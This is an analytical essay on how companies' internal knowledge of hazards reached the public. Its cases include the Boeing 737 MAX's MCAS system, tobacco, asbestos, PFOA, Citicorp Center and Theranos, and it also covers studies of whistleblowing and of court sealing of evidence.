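On 6 November Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that a false sensor reading could push the nose down, and explained what pilots should do. The bulletin did not mention MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, after deleting a reference to MCAS from its draft. Airlines then began asking questions, and on 10 November Boeing described MCAS in a message to them. A pilots' union passed the description on to its members, some of whom had been flying the MAX for over a year, and newspapers reported it within days.

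Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times spent the following months talking to engineers who knew how Boeing and the FAA had certified MCAS. In early March 2019, the newspaper sent its findings to Boeing and the FAA for comment. A few days later, on 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, again because a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The article, published on 17 March, revealed that Boeing had told the FAA in its safety analysis that MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, although the version in service could move it by 2.5.

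By then China, the European Union and Canada had banned the MAX from flying, and the FAA had followed on 13 March. The House committee opened its investigation that month.

Forkner's messages of November 2016 became public on 18 October 2019, when Boeing gave them to Congress. Boeing had given them to the Justice Department in February, before the second crash, but not to the FAA. On 30 October the committee questioned Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and displayed a June 2018 copy of the design document with the ten-second finding. He said he could not speak to it. Gates and colleagues took the document as the first sign that anyone at Boeing had questioned the assumption about pilots' reactions. The House investigators later traced the test behind the finding to 2012.

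In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 pages of employees' messages. In one, an employee wrote that "clowns" had designed the plane under the supervision of "monkeys". The release also included the email about the 2013 meeting. The committee collected about 600,000 pages and published its final report that September.

| Route | Main facts it brought out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from airlines | MCAS existed | November 2018 |
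| Accident investigators | A false reading from one sensor set off MCAS in both crashes | From November 2018 |
| Reporters, with engineers' help | Boeing's safety analysis understated the power of MCAS | March 2019 |
| Congress | The simulator test, the question about one sensor, Forkner's messages and the plan to play MCAS down | October 2019 to September 2020 |
| Insiders who contacted Congress | Pressure on factory workers and authorised representatives | October 2019 to September 2020 |

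Most of the insiders came forward after the crashes. Some used a web link described in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). One insider gave the committee a 2016 survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure".

Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, had raised concerns before the first crash, but only inside Boeing. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. He was worried about tired workers and skipped procedures, not MCAS. A congressman read the letter aloud at the hearing 16 months later.

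### Why one crash was not enough

By mid-November 2018, regulators, airlines and pilots knew that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the plane's nose down, but airlines kept flying the MAX for four more months.

Lion Air was easy to blame. The European Union had banned the airline from 2007 to 2016. Its mechanic had replaced the sensor the day before the crash, and the photographs he supplied as proof showed a different aircraft. On the flight after the repair, MCAS had pushed the nose down in the same way. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser and they landed safely, which seemed to show that a competent crew could cope.

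The same flight also supports the opposite view, because the crew needed a third pilot to find the solution. The captain did not record it in the maintenance log, so the next crew, on flight 610, never learned of it. That crew was experienced, with more than 5,100 hours on 737s for the captain and more than 4,200 for the first officer.

On 30 January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual was still "valid". It proposed that pilots should only have to read printed material about the system.

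The FAA had more alarming information than the public did. In December 2018 its staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. If the planes flew for 30 years and the risk were constant, that would mean a crash every two years and roughly one chance in nine of a crash in the next three months. The fleet was still small, so the risk that winter should have been lower, which may be why a few months of flying seemed tolerable while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened 89 days after the estimate.

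That December, Boeing also told the FAA that it had not used the simulator to test how pilots would cope with a combination of failures that set off MCAS. It admitted that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The FAA decided that none of this broke its rules. A year later, its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the crash estimate.

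Publishing Boeing's old emails in November 2018 might not have persuaded the FAA to ground the plane, since its own forecast of 15 crashes did not, but it might have persuaded others. Foreign regulators grounded the plane before the FAA did in March 2019, without having seen Boeing's simulator result or the FAA's forecast, which the committee published after a hearing that December.

### The charge of concealment

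The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Boeing's lawyer had replied in a letter of 3 September 2020 that employees told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times over many years, referring to it by name and describing it as new.

The committee concedes that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from regulators and that no rule required the company to share the simulator result. It also says it is difficult to know whether removing MCAS from the manuals was intentional deception or poor judgement. Its better argument is about how Boeing presented the system. A panel of international regulators found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. The panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded a special review if its engineers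 had understood the details. The FAA made matters worse by delegating 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

For more than 14 months, Boeing told neither its customers nor the FAA that a cockpit alert did not work on most 737 MAX planes. The alert was supposed to tell pilots on every MAX when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the software had tied it to an optional display. The company planned to fix the fault in 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but did not send it, and it gave Lion Air a manual dated August 2018 that described the alert as if it worked, although Boeing knew it did not. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, so its absence may not have caused either crash.

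Outsiders cannot check all of the committee's evidence. Many of its footnotes cite documents "on file with the Committee", so readers have to rely on the staff's description of them.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors later drop the charge if the company keeps its promises. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out this history.

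Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him. The verdict means only that the jurors were not sure of his guilt, and Boeing was not on trial. But the company's admission depended on what its employees had intended, and the only employee who stood trial was acquitted. A company may also admit to things to avoid a trial.

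The victims' families tried to overturn the agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without consulting them. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in February 2023 that this had violated their rights, but that he had no power to change the terms. He wrote that year that Boeing's crime might properly be considered "the deadliest corporate crime in US history" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today, *Crash victims’ families appeal US judge’s decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case*, 2025).

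In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

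O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he did not agree that dismissal was in the public interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he found the families' arguments compelling but thought case law prevented him from refusing merely because he disagreed with the government. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had respected the families' rights in 2025 and that it could not review the dismissal. It called the challenge to the 2021 agreement moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone.

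The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had told the families in 2023 that they were too early. The families asked all of the court's judges to hear the case in April (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*), and the court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Without a criminal trial of Boeing, prosecutors never had to present their evidence against it in open court.

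### How long it took

The hazard became public in November 2018, through the FAA's directive and news reports about MCAS. The best date for when Boeing's knowledge of it became public is 30 October 2019, when the committee displayed the ten-second finding. The starting date is less clear.

| Start date | Evidence inside Boeing | Delay to hazard disclosure | Delay to knowledge disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
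| November 2012 | Slow reaction in the simulator | 6 years | 7 years |
| December 2015 | Question about relying on one sensor | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| June 2016 | Questions after the test flight | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |

The count most naturally starts with the 2012 simulator test, because a danger sign need not be proof. There is also a case for starting in 2016, because the test involved an earlier, weaker version of MCAS, whereas by June 2016 engineers were discussing the more powerful version, false readings and repeated activation together. The MAX did not enter commercial service until May 2017. Passengers then flew on it for about 18 months before the hazard became public, and Boeing's earlier knowledge of the hazard became public 29 months after service began.

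The first crash led to the disclosure of the hazard. The two crashes killed all 346 passengers and crew, and the committee displayed the memo seven months after the second. The FAA grounded the plane after noticing how similar the crashes were, and Boeing's files played no part in that decision.

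## The seven delays compared, and whether victims came first

Across the seven cases, hazard disclosure came a median of 6 years after the company's first danger sign, and knowledge disclosure a median of 38 years after it. The table gives the main dates for each case. Figures in brackets are based on other defensible dates.

| Case | First internal danger sign | First visible harm | Hazard disclosure | Knowledge disclosure | Years to hazard disclosure | Years to knowledge disclosure | Main route | Harm before hazard disclosure? |
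|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, lung cancer | 1953 | By 1950 | 1950 (1964) | 1994 (1988) | minus 3 (11) | 41 (35) | Leak, then lawsuits | Yes |
| Asbestos, factory workers | 1933 (1935) | 1924 | 1924 | 1978 | minus 9 | 45 (43) | Lawsuit | Yes |
| Leaded gasoline, general public | 1922 | 1979 | 1965 (1925) | 1985 (1925) | 43 (3) | 63 (3) | Scientists, then historians | Yes, but unseen |
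| PFOA in tap water | 1984 (1961) | 2011 | 2000 (1980s) | 2001 | 16 (19 to 28) | 17 (40) | Lawsuit | Yes, but unseen |
| Climate, Exxon | 1977 | Unclear | 1965 (1988) | 2015 (1983) | minus 12 (11) | 38 (6) | Scientists, then journalists | No known victims |
| GM switch and airbags | 2005 (2002, 2006) | 2004 | 2014 | 2014 | 9 (8 to 12) | 9 (8 to 12) | Lawsuit | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2012 (2015, 2016) | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 6 (2.4 to 2.9) | 7 (3.4 to 3.9) | Crash inquiries, reporters, Congress | Yes |

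Choosing the dates that give the shortest delay in every case cuts the median delay to knowledge disclosure from 38 years to 8. Most of that change comes from leaded gasoline and climate, where the shorter figures count specialist publications that few people knew about as disclosure. The longer figures are a better guide to when the public found out.

### Why some secrets lasted longer

How long the knowledge stayed concealed correlates most closely with whether the harm was sudden or latent. The GM switch and the 737 MAX killed people in crashes, and the companies' knowledge became public after 9 and 7 years, respectively. In the other five cases, the harm built up slowly, and the shortest delay was 17 years. If latency made no difference, the two sudden cases would have the two shortest delays only one time in 21.

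Leaded gasoline allows a closer comparison, because the same companies were first warned about the danger to plant workers and to the public in the same year, 1922. The workers hallucinated and died, and within two years the public could learn that the companies had known of the danger to them. It took 63 years before the public could learn that the companies had also known of the danger of slowly poisoning everyone else.

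A likely reason is that a sudden disaster brings in investigators, who ask at the same time what went wrong and what the company knew. The two disclosures came at most a year apart for GM and Boeing, but 44 years apart for tobacco and 54 for asbestos.

Sudden deaths do not always attract investigators. The public had a description of MCAS within about two weeks of the first 737 MAX crash. But GM's crashes looked like ordinary accidents, and the first death the company admitted knowing about came more than nine years before the recall.

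How long a hazard took to become public depended largely on whether outsiders were already measuring it. Doctors could count lung cancers and examine asbestos weavers, and climate scientists could sample the air. For tobacco, asbestos and climate, outsiders published before the company's first known danger sign. Measuring lead pollution properly required a clean laboratory, which hardly anyone had before Clair Patterson. Equipment was less of an obstacle with PFOA and the GM switch, because a laboratory could have tested the tap water and anyone could have bought a switch, but outsiders had no reason to look. Measuring the hazard did not help people learn what the companies knew, which took 38 to 45 years for tobacco, asbestos and climate.

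The right to sue did not reliably shorten the delay. What the companies knew became public 40 years after the first smoker's lawsuit, about 9 years after Clarence Borel's asbestos suit, 3 years after the Meltons sued GM and less than 2 years after Wilbur Tennant sued DuPont. Leaded gasoline and climate had no injured plaintiff to make companies release their files, and disclosure took 63 and 38 years, but it took about as long for tobacco and asbestos, which did have plaintiffs. It seems to have mattered more whether the plaintiff's lawyers knew what to ask for and could afford to keep asking.

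These seven cases cannot establish a cause. They are famous cases, and the one-in-21 figure depends on a random sample. The explanations also overlap. The two sudden cases are the two most recent, so email or stronger regulators might explain their short delays. A recent case could also only be in the table if it came out fairly quickly, since a forty-year delay that began in 2012 would not end until 2052.

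### Whether any hazard surfaced before the harm

In the six cases other than climate, the hazard had harmed people before the public could learn of it. For leaded gasoline and PFOA, the warning came before anyone had traced an injury among the general public to the chemical. Patterson published 14 years before Herbert Needleman's study of children's teeth, and the Lubeck water district wrote to its customers 11 years before scientists announced the first probable links to disease. But when these warnings came, Americans had been breathing leaded exhaust for four decades, and people near the DuPont plant had been drinking PFOA for at least 16 years.

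Climate is hard to classify. When advisers warned President Johnson about global warming in 1965, nobody could name a person it had injured. Scientists had used physics to predict the harm, so disclosure of the hazard came first. But Exxon's internal knowledge reached newspaper readers only in 2015, long after warming had begun. The meaning of "before the harm" is also unclear for a hazard that accumulates, because fuel burned before 1965 contributed to later warming and a single death can rarely be blamed on warming alone.

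Leaded gasoline would be a second exception if Alice Hamilton's and Yandell Henderson's warnings of 1925 count as disclosure, since the fuel had been on sale for only two years. They too reasoned from what they knew of the poison, without waiting for victims among the public. In both cases the warning was public, and people kept burning the fuel for decades.

### Citicorp Center: repaired in secret

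Clearer examples of a danger exposed before mass injury come from outside the seven cases. One is the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey Manhattan tower that opened in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, stood the tower on four huge columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. Diagonal steel braces behind the outer walls helped it resist the wind. Morgenstern (1995) describes in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* how a student's question about the columns in June 1978 led LeMessurier to check how diagonal winds would affect the tower.

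LeMessurier calculated that a diagonal wind would raise the tension in some braces by 40 per cent. He had recently learned that the builders had bolted the braces together, although he had specified welding. The building's weight presses each joint together, so the bolts resist only the part of the wind's pull that the weight does not cancel. According to Morgenstern, the 40 per cent increase in tension therefore raised the load on the bolts by 160 per cent. These figures imply that the weight cancelled three-quarters of the original pull. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, they carry 65, which is 2.6 times as much.

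He estimated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint and bring down the tower would occur about once every 16 years. A 410-ton concrete block at the top, designed to reduce swaying, would make that once every 55 years, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off. By these estimates, if everyone had kept silent until 1995, the chance of at least one such storm by then would have been about two in three without the block and one in four with it.

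LeMessurier briefly considered staying silent or killing himself, but he told Citicorp on 2 August and city officials six days later. From August to October, welders worked at night, attaching steel plates over more than 200 joints. Hurricane Ella headed for New York on 1 September, before the work was finished, but then turned out to sea.

Several things made the repair possible. The engineer who found the flaw was eminent enough to be believed and willing to risk his career. The danger depended on a rare storm, which left time to act. The joints were easy to reach from inside the building, and a single rich owner could authorise the work. The highest repair estimate was $8 million, less than 5 per cent of the tower's construction cost.

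LeMessurier did not tell the public. Citicorp's press release said the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger", and he had suggested the cover story that new wind data had prompted the work. A reporter from *The New York Times* tried to reach him, but a newspaper strike began before they could talk. Kremer objects in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* that officials planned to evacuate 156 city blocks in an emergency but did not tell the people who lived and worked there. LeMessurier later defended his "white lies" as a way to avoid spreading terror.

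The concealment was deliberate, and both disclosures took 17 years. According to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*, the concealment ended because Morgenstern overheard the story at a party. Meanwhile, other engineers went 17 years without knowing to check their own buildings for the same mistake. Kremer reports that in 1996 LeMessurier told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he knew of another fifty-storey building likely to collapse, but would not identify it.

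Much of the story rests on LeMessurier's own account. He said he learned of the bolts only after the tower was finished, but a former colleague told Kremer that the two of them had discussed the change before LeMessurier's office approved it.

### Theranos: two years of faulty tests

Theranos, a California company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a full range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It began testing customers at Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. McGinn (2022) recounts in *Startup Ethics* that Theranos staff had by then been objecting for years. Before leaving in June 2008, the engineer Aaron Moore complained repeatedly that an early device was unreliable. Tyler Shultz, who joined in 2013, worked on an experiment in which a Theranos device detected 65 per cent of syphilis-positive samples on one run and 80 per cent on the next,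 but in its report on the test the company claimed 95 per cent.

In October 2014, 29 per cent of quality checks on Theranos's devices gave results outside the company's own acceptable range, according to inspection findings reported by Fortune (2016). The company kept using the machines. The concealment was deliberate. *USA v. Holmes*, an appeals court opinion (Nguyen, 2025), describes demonstrations in which visitors believed a Theranos device was testing their blood, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other manufacturers' machines.

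The problems at Theranos came out through several routes at once. Early in 2015 a pathologist who ran an industry blog tipped off John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Pulse Nigeria. In September a former employee complained to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived unannounced. On 15 October the newspaper reported that Theranos was using its own technique for only a small number of its 240 tests, according to CNNMoney (2015). The inspectors found that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos voided tens of thousands of results, and in July 2016 the regulator barred the company from running a laboratory.

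The exposure came seven years after Moore left, two years after the Walgreens launch and one year after the failed quality checks. Some patients had already received wrong results. One woman's test wrongly indicated that she had HIV, and another woman got incorrect pregnancy results. More than 75,000 customers in Arizona later got refunds of about $62 each. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients.

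Theranos was easier to expose than DuPont, partly because a customer could check a blood test by repeating it elsewhere. Jean-Louis Gassée, a former Apple executive, did so and found that his Theranos results differed significantly from Stanford Hospital's, according to Fortune (2015). The regulator could also enter the laboratory without waiting for a disaster, although it did so only after an insider complained.

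### The warnings that turned out to be wrong

The European Environment Agency, a European Union body, covered a wider set of 14 hazards in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The volume dates the first credible warning about radiation to 1896, about asbestos to 1898 and about CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, to 1974. Using the asbestos date would change the delay to hazard disclosure for factory workers from minus 9 years to minus 35. The volume concludes that even "loud and late" warnings went unheeded, so secrecy was often not the main obstacle. The second volume (2013) includes cases of companies that hid or ignored evidence, but five of its stories show the benefits of a quick response, according to PreventionWeb.

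Every case in the first volume was a warning that proved right. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international panels where possible, then national reviews, then journal articles.

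| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| True false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, a corn disease and swine flu. The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can kill people. In 1976, after one soldier died of a new strain, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. Officials stopped after 40 million vaccinations because the vaccine appeared to be causing a rare nerve disease. They had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

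Counting four false alarms in 88 cases, or less than 5 per cent, makes them look rarer than the evidence allows. Only 32 cases have a clear verdict of real risk or false alarm, and the four make up one in eight of those. If every unsettled case proved to be a false alarm, the total would rise to 36. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that their original analysis labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, which could explain why they found so few false alarms.

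The definition also leaves out warnings that frightened people without leading to regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the scare led British parents to refuse the vaccine. The review is therefore better evidence about mistaken regulation than about mistaken warnings. A list of alleged false alarms also cannot show what share of all warnings are false, because it leaves out alarms that companies investigated and dropped without telling anyone.

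The Citicorp flaw may have been a false alarm. Dat Duthinh, an engineer at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reanalysed the tower using wind-tunnel data from a model of similar proportions. According to NIST's *Blown Away*, he concluded that a tower safely designed for winds striking its faces would also have withstood diagonal winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. Engineers in the 1970s had overstated the load from diagonal winds by treating it as steady forces that peaked on two faces at once. But Duthinh's analysis did not include neighbouring buildings or the tower's exact shape, as Engineers Ireland notes. LeMessurier could not have done this calculation in 1978, and strengthening the joints was the right decision given the figures he had.

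## Studies of large samples: who exposes misconduct and what courts keep sealed

Lawsuits helped to bring out company files in four of the seven cases, but famous cases are a poor guide to how often each route to exposure works. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged financial frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding frauds that managers or directors revealed themselves, employees were the first to expose 17 per cent, the largest share, and law firms only 3 per cent.

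### Who exposed the frauds

The study began with 2,171 shareholder class actions filed under federal securities law. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price, so the list should include nearly every fraud that mattered to investors, along with many suits that had no merit. Dyck and colleagues kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and a few other groups. They call the remaining 216 cases frauds, but the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

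They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the misconduct. A law student and at least one of the economists classified each case separately, and a year later the economists reclassified them all without looking at the first answers. The person the press calls the whistleblower was often not the one who started it. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* instead.

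Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were harder to identify because they have good reason to stay hidden. Dyck and colleagues credited them with an exposure if bets against the company were unusually heavy in the three months before it. This raised the short sellers' count from 5 to 22, which is probably too high, since heavy betting can also mean that rumours were already spreading.

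Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, and the table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

| First to expose the fraud | Cases | Share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
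| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues gave somewhat different shares: 19 per cent for employees, 16 for industry regulators, 14 each for the media and auditors, and 6 for the SEC. It used 230 cases, according to NBER's summary, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. In both versions employees rank first, well ahead of the SEC, which polices securities fraud. Industry regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exposed more frauds than the SEC, sometimes while investigating something else.

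Law firms score so low partly because the study gives no credit to a lawyer who obtains documents after a scandal has begun. By this rule, Merrell Williams would rank above the whole Minnesota legal team. Another reason is a 1995 law that lets shareholders' lawyers demand a company's documents only once they have some evidence of fraud. Robert Bilott did not face this restriction when he asked for DuPont's files.

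### Careers and cash rewards

In 37 per cent of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. One of them was George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, whose case concerned safety standards. He said that if he had it to do over again, he wouldn't. The employees who spoke up had decided that it was worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

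Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out through another outside route. Journalists who broke a story did better. Three years later, one of the 17 in the comparison (6 per cent) was in a lesser job, compared with 26 per cent of colleagues who had held similar posts at the same publication. The journalists who broke stories were hardly more likely than those colleagues to have been promoted.

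Employees were more likely to expose fraud when they could be rewarded for it. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so these rewards are most relevant to healthcare fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds and 14 per cent of the others. With 26 employee cases in all, this works out at 7 of 17 healthcare frauds and 19 of 135 others. The estimate therefore depends on a few people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

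Dyck and colleagues checked some other explanations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to speak up, and healthcare still stood out after they allowed for the number of management layers in each industry. A smaller share of suits failed or settled for a trivial sum in healthcare than elsewhere, which suggests that rewards were not tempting people to invent frauds.

In the three reward cases that had settled, the payments were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, and came after five to ten years. Without a reward scheme, inside information can be hard to sell. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried betting against its shares, then approached a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He received only a small consulting contract, from the lawyer.

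Protecting whistleblowers' jobs seemed to achieve less and may not have helped at all, though the evidence is weak. According to Dyck and colleagues, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 per cent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced such protection. But the same reforms made auditors more active, and their share rose from 6 to 24 per cent, which left a smaller share for everyone else. Among the frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share fell only from about 19 to 17 per cent.

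In a summary of the study, Dyck and colleagues argue for extending cash rewards to corporate fraud in general. The healthcare result is a good reason to try, but it does not show that rewards would work as well for exposing hazards.

### Why a safety hazard is different

Large companies have to publish accounts, and many people make a living by looking for mistakes in them. Short sellers, analysts and auditors together exposed 59 of the 152 frauds (39 per cent). Nobody has the same reason to look for a rat study with bad results, and no published document would reveal one.

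False accounts also seem to be discovered sooner than industrial dangers. The median period covered by the shareholders' lawsuits was 1.2 years, while the shortest delay to knowledge disclosure among the seven industrial cases was 7 years. A lawsuit may not cover the whole fraud, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A company that invents its profits eventually runs short of cash, whereas one with a toxic product can keep making real profits from it for decades.

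Employees may also be a less useful source on hazards than on fraud. Dyck and colleagues note that few frauds can happen without several people knowing. Several people did know about DuPont's water tests, but the evidence about the GM switch lay in separate departments for years. Existing rewards also fit hazards badly. The False Claims Act pays a share of the money the government recovers, so an engineer who reports that a switch is killing private motorists may receive nothing.

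And the sample includes only frauds that someone exposed. The next question is how many nobody did, which takes other methods to estimate.

### When the local newspaper closes

The media's large weighted share comes mostly from national publications. Of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers exposed, 10 appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* or *The New York Times*. Managers of a small-town factory are more likely to worry about the local paper, and economists can measure whether they do because many such papers have closed.

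Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness?*, compared industrial plants in counties where a local newspaper had closed with plants that the same companies owned in other counties. Toxic emissions rose 10 per cent in the affected counties relative to the others. Because the comparison is within each company, a change in company-wide environmental policy can't explain the result. The plants released more toxic chemicals per unit of output rather than producing more. The effect was larger where there were already few newspapers per resident, and the spread of online media did not reduce it.

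*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2021) found that closures also led to more violations of other kinds, including breaches of consumer-protection law. Jonas Heese, one of the researchers, told Corporate Crime Reporter that toxic emissions rose by about 18 per cent (*Jonas Heese on the Effects of Local Newspaper Closures on Corporate Misconduct*). He had expected local papers to be poor watchdogs, because they have little money and local companies buy their advertising.

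Heese's emissions figures came from factories' own reports to the EPA, which anyone could look up. Managers apparently behaved better when a local reporter might write about those figures. This is good evidence that the press deters harm, but weaker evidence of how often reporters uncover something a company has hidden.

### How discovery became private

Over the past forty years it has become harder for product-safety lawyers to pass on what they find in a company's files.

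From 1938 the federal rules required parties to file much of their discovery material in court, which is how Ron Motley came across the evidence log in Newark. Courts did not routinely issue protective orders in the late 1970s, and some had begun to strike them down for violating free speech.

The Supreme Court ended that argument in 1984 with *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*. A small religious group, the Aquarian Foundation, had sued the newspaper, and a judge ordered the group to disclose its members and financial supporters but barred the newspaper from making the information public. The Supreme Court upheld the restriction. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that pretrial depositions "are not public components of a civil trial", and refused a colleague's request to remove the line. Claims Journal notes that Powell had been a director of Philip Morris, but seven other justices also voted to uphold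 the order.

Believers and donors have an obvious interest in privacy, but companies soon used the ruling to protect very different material. In 1985 a judge in a case against Ford complained that courts were being "bombarded" with requests for protective orders. Two years later a guide from the defence lawyers' main trade group advised lawyers to seek such orders even when they "can make no special claim of confidentiality".

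The second change was to Rule 5(d), which governs what the parties file with the court. Judges and clerks had complained for years about storing discovery papers, which could run to millions of pages in one case. An attempt to stop the filing had failed some twenty years earlier after *The New York Times* and Senator Edward Kennedy objected, but hardly anyone objected in the late 1990s. The committee that drafts the rules first proposed that parties "need not" file discovery material, then changed this to "must not", and the new rule took effect in 2000.

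Since the rule took effect, a lawyer or reporter can no longer expect to find a company's secrets by browsing the file of someone else's case. The rule does not itself stop people from disclosing documents they have. Bilott sent DuPont's papers to the EPA the year after it took effect.

### What judges sealed in 115 cases

Levine and Girion (2019), in *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*, their testimony to a House subcommittee, describe how Reuters collected the first good national figures on court secrecy. Reuters used software to search the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016, and found sealed material in at least 65 per cent of product liability cases. That figure includes cases where the sealed material was trade secrets or medical records, which courts may properly seal.

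Four reporters then spent several months reading the court records of 115 of the largest groups of product liability suits from the previous 20 years. In each group, the courts had combined similar claims before one judge. The 115 groups included nearly 250,000 suits over drugs, cars, medical devices and other products. The reporters could not read the sealed pages, so they worked out the contents from unredacted passages and other public filings that described them.

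Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in 55 of the 115 cases examined, according to Claims Journal. In 85 per cent of those 55, or about 47, the judge gave no explanation, although the law nearly always requires one. In at least 31 of the 115, judges had sealed entire legal arguments about the strength of the evidence.

The reporters counted a case only when the public record made the subject clear, so 55 may be too low. But they judged for themselves what was "relevant to public health", and some of the sealed evidence may have repeated what regulators already knew. Reuters also reports that hundreds of thousands of people died or were seriously injured after judges sealed evidence in a handful of cases. That figure counts the harm that came later, so it doesn't show how much of it openness would have prevented.

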